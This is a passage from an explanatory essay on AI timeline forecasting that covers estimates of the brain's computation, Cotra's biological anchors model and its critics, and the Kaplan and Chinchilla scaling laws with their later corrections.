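| Retina, from neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 5 to 50,000 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | about 500,000 |
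| Landauer limit, at one FLOP per bit | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 million |

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one chip computes as fast as two brains but uses 100 times as much power as one brain. A large company could now reach even Dettmers's figure with half a million chips, which would draw about a gigawatt. Sharma estimates that the world's data centers already did 1.8 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of AI work in 2024. That work uses less precise numbers and needs less communication than the test Dettmers chose, so the comparison overstates how fast the chips would run that test.

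Speed is also the easiest of the brain's resources to match. Carlsmith cites a finding that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses hold about 59 to 590 terabytes. A V100 has about 0.03 terabytes of memory. Ten V100s reach his best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but storing the synapses would take 2,000 to 20,000. Much smaller networks have the same problem. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten times what a V100 can hold.

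The chip also has to fetch a synapse's strength from memory every time a spike arrives. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second, that is about 6 to 590 terabytes a second, and Rubin can move 22 terabytes a second. One chip would be enough at the low end, but the high end would take 27 chips, even if they fetched only the data they needed. Memory has lagged behind computing speed, as Dettmers predicted. Between the V100 and Rubin, peak speed rose about 500-fold, partly through the use of numbers with fewer bits, while memory bandwidth rose only about 22-fold.

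### The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and he predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have this much computing power in the 2020s. By that estimate he was right, since a V100 GPU performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000 in 2020.

In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil expected hardware to reach that level around 2020 and AI to reach human intelligence around 2030. The hardware forecast was roughly right. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. A buyer could also have got 10¹⁶ FLOP/s from 100 V100 GPUs for about $1 million. Spread over three years of constant use, that is $38 an hour, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine.

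Grace reasoned that if AI needed only hardware, it should be replacing well-paid people once hardware comparable to the brain cost $100 an hour, which is what they earn. In 2015 she calculated that hardware would reach this price in about four years by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation, and that it already had by Moravec's. Her own estimate, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), gave 2022 to 2029, if prices fell tenfold every four years.

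Cheap hardware enabled much of the progress in AI. Dettmers points out that good ideas about neural networks from the 1990s were impractical until graphics chips made them fast enough, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 graphics chips. This is evidence that Moravec was partly right when he argued that a lack of computing power was what held AI back.

But human-level AI did not arrive when computers reached the brain's estimated speed. By 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku was faster than the top of the range Carlsmith estimated by counting spikes. Five years later, AI agents still failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and most of their progress on it came in the following 13 months. That progress came long after hardware had passed most estimates of the brain's computation, so the date of hardware parity would not have helped predict it. Kurzweil allowed about ten years for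 software to catch up, and his forecast for 2030 is still unresolved.

The main omission in these forecasts was the computation needed to make the software. Once trained, GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which a V100 chip could perform in a few thousandths of a second if the model fitted in its memory. Training GPT-3 would have taken the same chip 100 years at full speed.

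## Turn a brain estimate into a date

A forecast that accounts for training needs an estimate of the compute needed to train a network that matches the brain. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had asked for Carlsmith's study. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she tried to forecast when a single training run could produce transformative AI, by which she meant AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

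Her model compares the compute a developer would need with the compute a developer could afford. Better methods lower the first every year, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips raise the second. The forecast is the year in which they meet:

FLOP required with 2020 methods ÷ gains from better methods = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The first quantity, the required compute, is by far the hardest to estimate. Cotra used six estimates based on facts about brains or evolution, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right one.

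### The compute in a human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the computation a person's brain does while growing up. Cotra put the brain's speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's best guess, and assumed that people take about a billion seconds (32 years) to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only about three times the training compute of GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used as much compute as 500 human lifetimes. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after that, they reached about 5,000 lifetimes by December 2026. A higher estimate of the brain's speed doesn't necessarily raise the anchor above what models have already used. The top of Carlsmith's range from counting spikes, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok-3 exceeded.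 Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would raise it far enough, to 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be too little, because networks already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She therefore raised the median by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

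She then adjusted for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP without being transformative, so she ruled out all lower amounts. She also reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, because she thought some company would probably have paid for such a run if it were enough. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The cost of training a brain-sized network

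Cotra put most of her probability on three anchors that start from the size of the network instead. She calculated the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the network does per subjective second, which is the time a person would take to go through the same experience. She used 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 architectures to be less efficient than the brain.
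- P is the number of parameters. A typical network of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
- K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters this gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.
- H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that each example takes before the network gets useful feedback.

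The effective horizon length describes training, while METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do. A network that predicts text gets feedback after every token, so its effective horizon is about a second or less. But Cotra suspected that transformative AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. A developer might likewise have to let two similar networks study a profession for months to find out which is better at learning it.

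She didn't know which length was right, so she made separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the medium horizon the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra used a wide range of values for each input and got a somewhat lower median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Her medians for short and long horizons were 10³¹ and 10³⁸, so her uncertainty about feedback alone covered seven orders of magnitude.

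She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. Developers could have a network imitate people, ask people to rate its actions as it worked, or train it on short steps of reasoning that it could later combine. All three are now common, which is evidence against the long horizon. Today's models get much of their ability from predicting tokens, although their reinforcement learning may give feedback only at the end of a task.

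*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the model, instead treats METR's results as ruling out the short horizon. It argues that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that this has not been enough for AGI. This confuses the time a task takes people with the time between feedback in training. A network that got feedback every few seconds in training might still learn to do tasks that take days.

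Cotra worked through a smaller case that we can now compare with events. She estimated what it would take to train a network that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

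ARC-AGI-3 tests nearly this ability, and models still failed it almost completely in March 2026, although Grok 4 had used 25 times the compute Cotra estimated the year before. GPT-6 Astra did well on it by September. Her estimate may therefore have been too low. But nobody had trained the kind of network she described, and a general language model may need more compute than that network would to learn this one skill.

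### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula with fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra counted one parameter for each byte. Evolution searched among compact genomes, each describing how to grow a large brain, rather than setting each synapse separately, and perhaps developers could search in a similar way. With a horizon of about five years, the median estimate was 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

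Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because it would have to do about 400,000 times as much computation per second for each parameter as her brain-sized network. She also pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost, a mouse-like network that quickly learned video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had made one.

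For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 600 million years (10¹⁶ seconds) ago. She used nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons, to represent the average ancestor:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Leaving out larger animals makes less difference than one might expect. By the same method, all the people alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. Some summaries of the report give the wrong total, including the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, which has 10⁴⁵.

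If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, it used as much computation every 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training run. Cotra made a similar comparison with AlphaStar to argue that developers could do much better than evolution, because its populations were larger than necessary and survival is a very noisy test for selecting animals.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted the compute needed to simulate animals' neurons but not their environment. Rerunning evolution would require both, and simulating the environment could take many orders of magnitude more compute, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper limit. The objection matters less for forecasting, because no leading developer is trying to produce AI by simulating evolution.

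Cotra gave the six anchors these weights:

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She thought it 80% likely that the amount of compute in the long horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and 90% likely that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less, would be. She then divided the rest according to how plausible each anchor seemed to her.

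### Spending, chips and methods

To get from compute to a date, Cotra forecast three trends. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her figures:

- **Spending:** $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, doubling about every two years until 2040 and eventually limited to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- **Chip prices:** 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years.
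- **Methods:** the compute required halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra limited the total improvement to between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

We can work out a date for the medium horizon. In 2025 a developer could afford 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of better methods would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, which leaves a gap of 7.1 orders of magnitude. Each year, spending closes 0.15 of an order of magnitude, cheaper chips close 0.12 and better methods close 0.15:

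7.1 ÷ 0.42 = 17 years

The date is therefore about 2042. With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050. Other inputs she considered plausible changed the result a great deal. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her conservative, best and aggressive estimates for 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45%. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

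Her forecast of physical compute was very accurate. She expected the largest run of 2025 to use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about a quarter more. Some of this was luck, because she was probably too pessimistic about chips and too optimistic about spending. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, partly because large companies pay less than the rental prices she had used. She also said that a $1 billion run by 2025 now looked less likely.

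That year she also moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. A tenfold improvement in chips brings the medium-horizon date forward by only 2.4 years (1 ÷ 0.42), so most of the ten-year revision must have come from other changes in her views.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about quantities similar to Cotra's. About 30 answered the relevant questions. Their more cautious median forecasts implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and chip performance per dollar every 4.1 years. Hadshar put these forecasts into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090.

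The superforecasters expected faster progress in methods than Cotra did, with the requirement halving every 1.6 years, but not by enough to make up for the slower growth in spending. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, though Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already higher.

### Davidson's model and Crox's check

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's effect on its own development. AI that can do some of the work in research and production speeds up both, which brings better AI sooner. The median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's earlier essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

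Suppose the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, the transition takes 7.2 years. Finishing in three years would require growth to speed up to about 22-fold a year. In Davidson's model, automation provides this kind of acceleration.

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

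The figure of 3.6 is probably too high for Cotra's later years, because her trends for 2025 onwards multiply to only 2.3 to 2.6 a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data, gives an original rate of about 2.5 and a corrected one of about 12. By all these figures, growth was much faster than the forecasters had assumed. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by a factor of 10¹², roughly the gap Astral Codex Ten describes between the AI of 2020 and AGI.

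| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original inputs (*Takeoff speeds update*) | 30 |
| 3.6× | Expected growth (Astral Codex Ten) | 22 |
| 10.7× | Crox, from Epoch AI's data | 12 |
| 12× | *Takeoff speeds update*, from Epoch AI's data | 11 |

The same calculation gives a date for each anchor. It starts from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and assumes that growth continues at a constant rate.

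| Anchor | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in late 2024, but transformative AI has not followed. This makes an already unlikely anchor less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because Cotra gave half of its probability to larger amounts of compute. The short-horizon anchor can be tested in a similar way in 2027. Dates in the 2030s are less reliable because they assume that spending can keep growing as it has.

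The high and low anchors roughly cancel out in the model's average, so keeping only the medium horizon gives nearly the same date. Astral Codex Ten concludes from this that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, but anyone who believed in one particular anchor would have got a very different date. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the short and long horizons give dates 13 years apart, while correcting the growth rate moves the medium horizon's date by nine years. Faster growth narrows the gap between the short and long horizons, to seven years at 10.7-fold a year.

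The retrospective also notes that the corrected date of 2030 fits current expectations. Those expectations are forecasts too, and may share the model's mistakes. The corrected model has more accurate growth rates, but we won't know whether its thresholds are right until someone builds transformative AI or passes the thresholds without building it.

### The algorithmic progress rate

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. According to Astral Codex Ten, this rate was expected to be 30% a year (1.3-fold) but was measured at 200% (3-fold). Correcting it alone raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold, which shortens the time needed for the 10¹²-fold increase from 22 years to 13. Much of the remaining difference came from longer training runs, which the earlier models had left out.

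Cotra took her rate mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six networks for classifying photographs, released between 2012 and 2019, and measured how much compute each needed in training to do as well as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Across all six networks, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

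She then slowed this rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, because sorting photographs is a narrow task with a clear score and she thought researchers would find it easier to improve than the many abilities that transformative AI needs. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, the 3.6-fold growth would have been about 4.7-fold and the 10¹²-fold increase would have taken 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four of the ten years between 22 and 12, and most of the rest comes from the difference between the study's rate and Epoch AI's.

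Astral Codex Ten attributes that difference to task difficulty. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with difficulty. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for reaching AlexNet's level, but there was still much more room for improvement on the hardest tasks. Cotra's argument about narrow tasks was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

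She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, later traced the problem to the model's use of a single fixed value for how fast methods improve, even though it used wide distributions for the required compute. The model therefore left out one of its largest uncertainties, and its 8% chance of affordable compute by 2030 was probably too confident.

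### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, replied to Cotra with *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The method already had a poor record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Yudkowsky's main argument, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, was that brains and AI systems may use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs.

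He also doubted that better methods are equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. If methods halve the compute needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years, ten years of progress should be equivalent to 8 to 16 times the compute. He therefore challenged his readers to play Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. But in 2006 researchers had only just begun to find ways of training networks with many layers, and hardly anyone would expect 16 times the compute to make up for that. Even at the rate measured since 2020, which is 3-fold a year, the old methods would need about 59,000 times as much compute, and they still might not work.

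The Go example was a good reason to think Cotra's rate was too slow, and later measurements confirmed that it was. Judging by current forecasts, Yudkowsky was also right to think 2050 was too late. He argued that if deep learning couldn't produce human-level AI until the 2050s, people would probably find another approach first.

So far, models have improved mostly through more compute and better versions of the same methods, as Cotra assumed, and not through a new approach that would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten counts only one important break since 2020, the 2024 change that let models reason for longer before answering, and considers it too small to undermine Cotra's forecast. Yudkowsky's argument about brains remains untested, because steady progress from compute doesn't show that any of the six anchors marks the point where AI becomes transformative.

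### Moore's law after 2040

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of compute, even enough to rerun evolution.

Chip prices have followed Cotra's forecast fairly closely. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips commonly used in AI research and every 2.95 years for the fastest graphics chips. Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years is between the two. But a doubling every 2.5 years is only a 1.3-fold improvement per year, which explains about an eighth of the recent 10.7-fold growth on a logarithmic scale.

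The objection is much stronger for the second half of the century. In Cotra's model, spending reaches its limit of 1% of GDP in the 2040s, and better methods eventually reach limits too. After that, nearly all the growth comes from cheaper chips. The model gives a 32% chance that the compute first becomes affordable between 2050 and 2100, and most of that probability depends on chips improving for decades in ways nobody can yet describe. Cotra had little confidence in her chip forecast beyond about 2040.

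Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more important criticism. A reader could have seen how much the date depended on that paper by trying faster and slower rates of progress in the model.

### Using the anchors as bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still defended the method. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the anchors are useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive, even if they can't give an exact date.

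*Fermi estimate of future training runs (2021)* assumes that a network able to do one second's worth of the brain's computation each time it runs could match a person on any task that takes a second or less. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, such a network needs at most 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters. Most tasks should need far fewer, since each probably uses only a small part of the brain. The paper concludes that even if methods didn't improve, training runs in the following 20 to 50 years could plausibly be large enough to produce networks that match people on most tasks.

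This argument against very late dates has held up well. Anyone who thought in 2020 that human-level AI was centuries away had to explain why the compute to train a brain-sized network, which might be affordable within decades, wouldn't be enough. But the argument doesn't guarantee a latest date. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor would be too low, and an upper limit on the compute required implies a latest date only if available compute keeps growing.

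The anchors give much weaker evidence against early dates, because a network may not need to do everything a brain does and methods can improve faster than expected. Policymakers who took the model's 8% chance by 2030 as a reason not to prepare would have relied on the part of the model that proved most wrong.

Some of Cotra's successors have kept her approach to growth but stopped using brains to set the threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute required, so the threshold is based on how well existing AI systems perform.

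## Work out what a brain-sized network would gain and cost

Cotra estimated the cost of a brain-sized network from facts about brains. Scaling laws give a second estimate, based on networks already trained, and also predict how much better a larger network would be. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, by the lowest estimate. Its loss and cost would both depend on how much text it trained on, so a forecaster first has to know how network size trades off against the amount of training text.

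### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the amount ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network made little difference. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. What mattered was size, text and compute, and loss fell as a power of each. For a network with N parameters and plenty of text, they found

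L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

so doubling the size lowers the loss by 5%.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training text. They found that a developer with ten times the compute should train a network about five times as large on less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because in the same laws loss falls faster with text (an exponent of 0.095) than with size (0.076). This is because large networks learn more from each token and make most of their progress early. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended stopping training when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

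Developers mostly followed this advice. Four of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

The 2020 law predicts that loss will fall 30%, from 1.41 at 10¹² parameters to 0.99 at 10¹⁴. That is encouraging for a brain-sized network, but Kaplan and colleagues warned against extrapolating the law that far. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has to level off above zero. Their laws also contradict each other beyond about 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten, because the law for compute then predicts a lower loss than the law for text allows.

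### The correction of 2022

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found the best size for a given budget in three ways:

- They trained each size of network for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
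- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on networks of many sizes. A network that was too small or too large did worse, so the best size was at the bottom of a valley.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods showed that network size and training text should grow about equally as compute increases. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. Over a millionfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 gives a network 24,000 times as large, while 0.50 gives one 1,000 times as large. DeepMind then tested the result by training Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while the much larger Gopher scored 60.0%.

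Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should. But according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), DeepMind's exponent appears even when the learning rate is never lowered. The paper attributes the disagreement to a combination of smaller choices, including how to count the compute in the last layer and how to tune each network.

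*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. The OpenAI team left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up only 5% of the total in its 48-layer network but 94% in one with 2 layers and a width of 128. The 2024 paper simulated networks with DeepMind's formula, applied OpenAI's counting method and range of sizes, and got roughly OpenAI's exponent. The counting method therefore changed the advice for the largest networks, even though it made a significant difference to the parameter count only in tiny ones.

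### The formula and its constants

The formula from the third method is now the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

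| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) published the corrected values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They noticed that the original constants put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and DeepMind's other two methods also gave about 20. They recovered the results of about 240 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each loss from the color of its dot. Fitting the formula to these results gave new constants that put the optimum at about 20.

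One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The same mistake made the margin of error so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would have taken 600,000 training runs to justify. The paper also printed β rounded to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens.

### The gain from 10¹⁴ parameters

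The table applies the corrected constants to three real models and two hypothetical ones trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The losses are for DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they can't be compared with the losses OpenAI published for its own code.

| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
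| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Trillion-parameter network | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |
| Brain-sized network | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.007 | 0.005 | 1.829 |

Increasing size alone lowers the loss very little. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ parameters lowers the size term from 0.032 to 0.007 (or from 0.034 to 0.007 with the original constants). If the text stays at 20 trillion tokens, the loss falls from 1.878 to 1.852, or 1.4%. Even an infinitely large network would lower the loss by only 0.032.

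That step multiplies the training compute by 100. Using all the extra compute to train on more text instead would give a loss of 1.855, which is about the same. Making the network ten times as large and training it on ten times as much text would do better, with a loss of 1.844.

The brain-sized network reaches 1.829 only if the text grows too, and then its training takes

6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

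This is 10,000 times the compute of the trillion-parameter network, and about an eighth of Cotra's median for her short-horizon anchor.

A 0.049 fall in loss might matter more than its size suggests. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla answered 7.6 percentage points more of the exam questions correctly. The brain-sized network would also remove about 80% of the trillion-parameter network's loss above the floor. The formula can't predict whether that would lead to new abilities.

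The cost is for a dense network, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture of experts with the proportions of Kimi K2.5 would use only 3.2 × 10¹² of its 10¹⁴ parameters on each token. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 2.5 times as much as Grok 4's training. So a company could soon afford to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, if the network used only about 3% of them on each token.

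The formula can't predict how good that network would be, because DeepMind fitted it to dense networks. Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that extra experts help less as networks grow, though they add that the experiments used a fixed amount of text and may have underestimated the benefit.

### Why developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter

Training a network on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ratio leaves out the cost of running the network afterward, when the developer pays for every token that users read or generate. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that developers usually respond by training a smaller network on more than twenty tokens per parameter.

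Suppose DeepMind had wanted to match Chinchilla's loss with a network half the size. According to the formula, it would have needed 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, and 30% more training compute. But generating each token would then take half as much compute, a saving of 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular product easily reaches.

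Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies about 40 training tokens per parameter. Researchers have tested ratios as high as 10,000. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek found the best ratio to be lower for higher-quality text.

This practice delays a brain-sized network. As long as companies pay to serve many users, they have a reason to spend extra compute on something other than size. The practice is also one reason parameter counts have grown so unevenly since 2021.

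### How far the formula reaches

A forecast for 10¹⁴ parameters extrapolates the formula far beyond the networks used to fit it. The network would be 6,000 times as large as the largest of those and would be trained on 4,000 times as much text. Chinchilla extends the tested range, but the brain-sized network would still need two million times Chinchilla's compute.

The floor is the least reliable constant at this scale. Its standard error is 0.03, about half the 0.061 gap between the trillion-parameter network's loss and the floor. The original constants give that network a loss of 1.79, which would be impossible if the corrected floor of 1.82 were right. If the true floor is lower, much more improvement may be possible than the table suggests.

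The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best size grew more slowly at large budgets than at small ones, so even their own advice might make the largest networks too big. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, attack the assumption that size and text lower the loss independently. Their measurements at Meta show that increasing both together helps more than the separate effects add up to. They propose

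L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the old formula when k = 1.

They tested both formulas on runs larger than any in the fit. On Meta's own runs, the old formula's average error was 5.2% and the new one's was 0.7%. On a second set of runs, the errors were similar, at 2.5% and 2.3%. At these losses, a 5% error is about 0.1, which is twice the brain-sized network's gain over the trillion-parameter one. At the compute of leading models, the two formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ by up to 100-fold.

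Anyone who fits a new scaling law should use runs with widely varying numbers of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if every run has 20 tokens per parameter, size and text always rise together. The fit then can't separate their effects on the loss. The law may still work for larger networks with 20 tokens per parameter, but not for one with too little text to keep that ratio. The researchers found that 13 of 24 published sets of runs varied the ratio too little, though DeepMind's varied it enough. Their own experiments used only very small networks, of up to 77 million parameters.

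### The 2030 forecast

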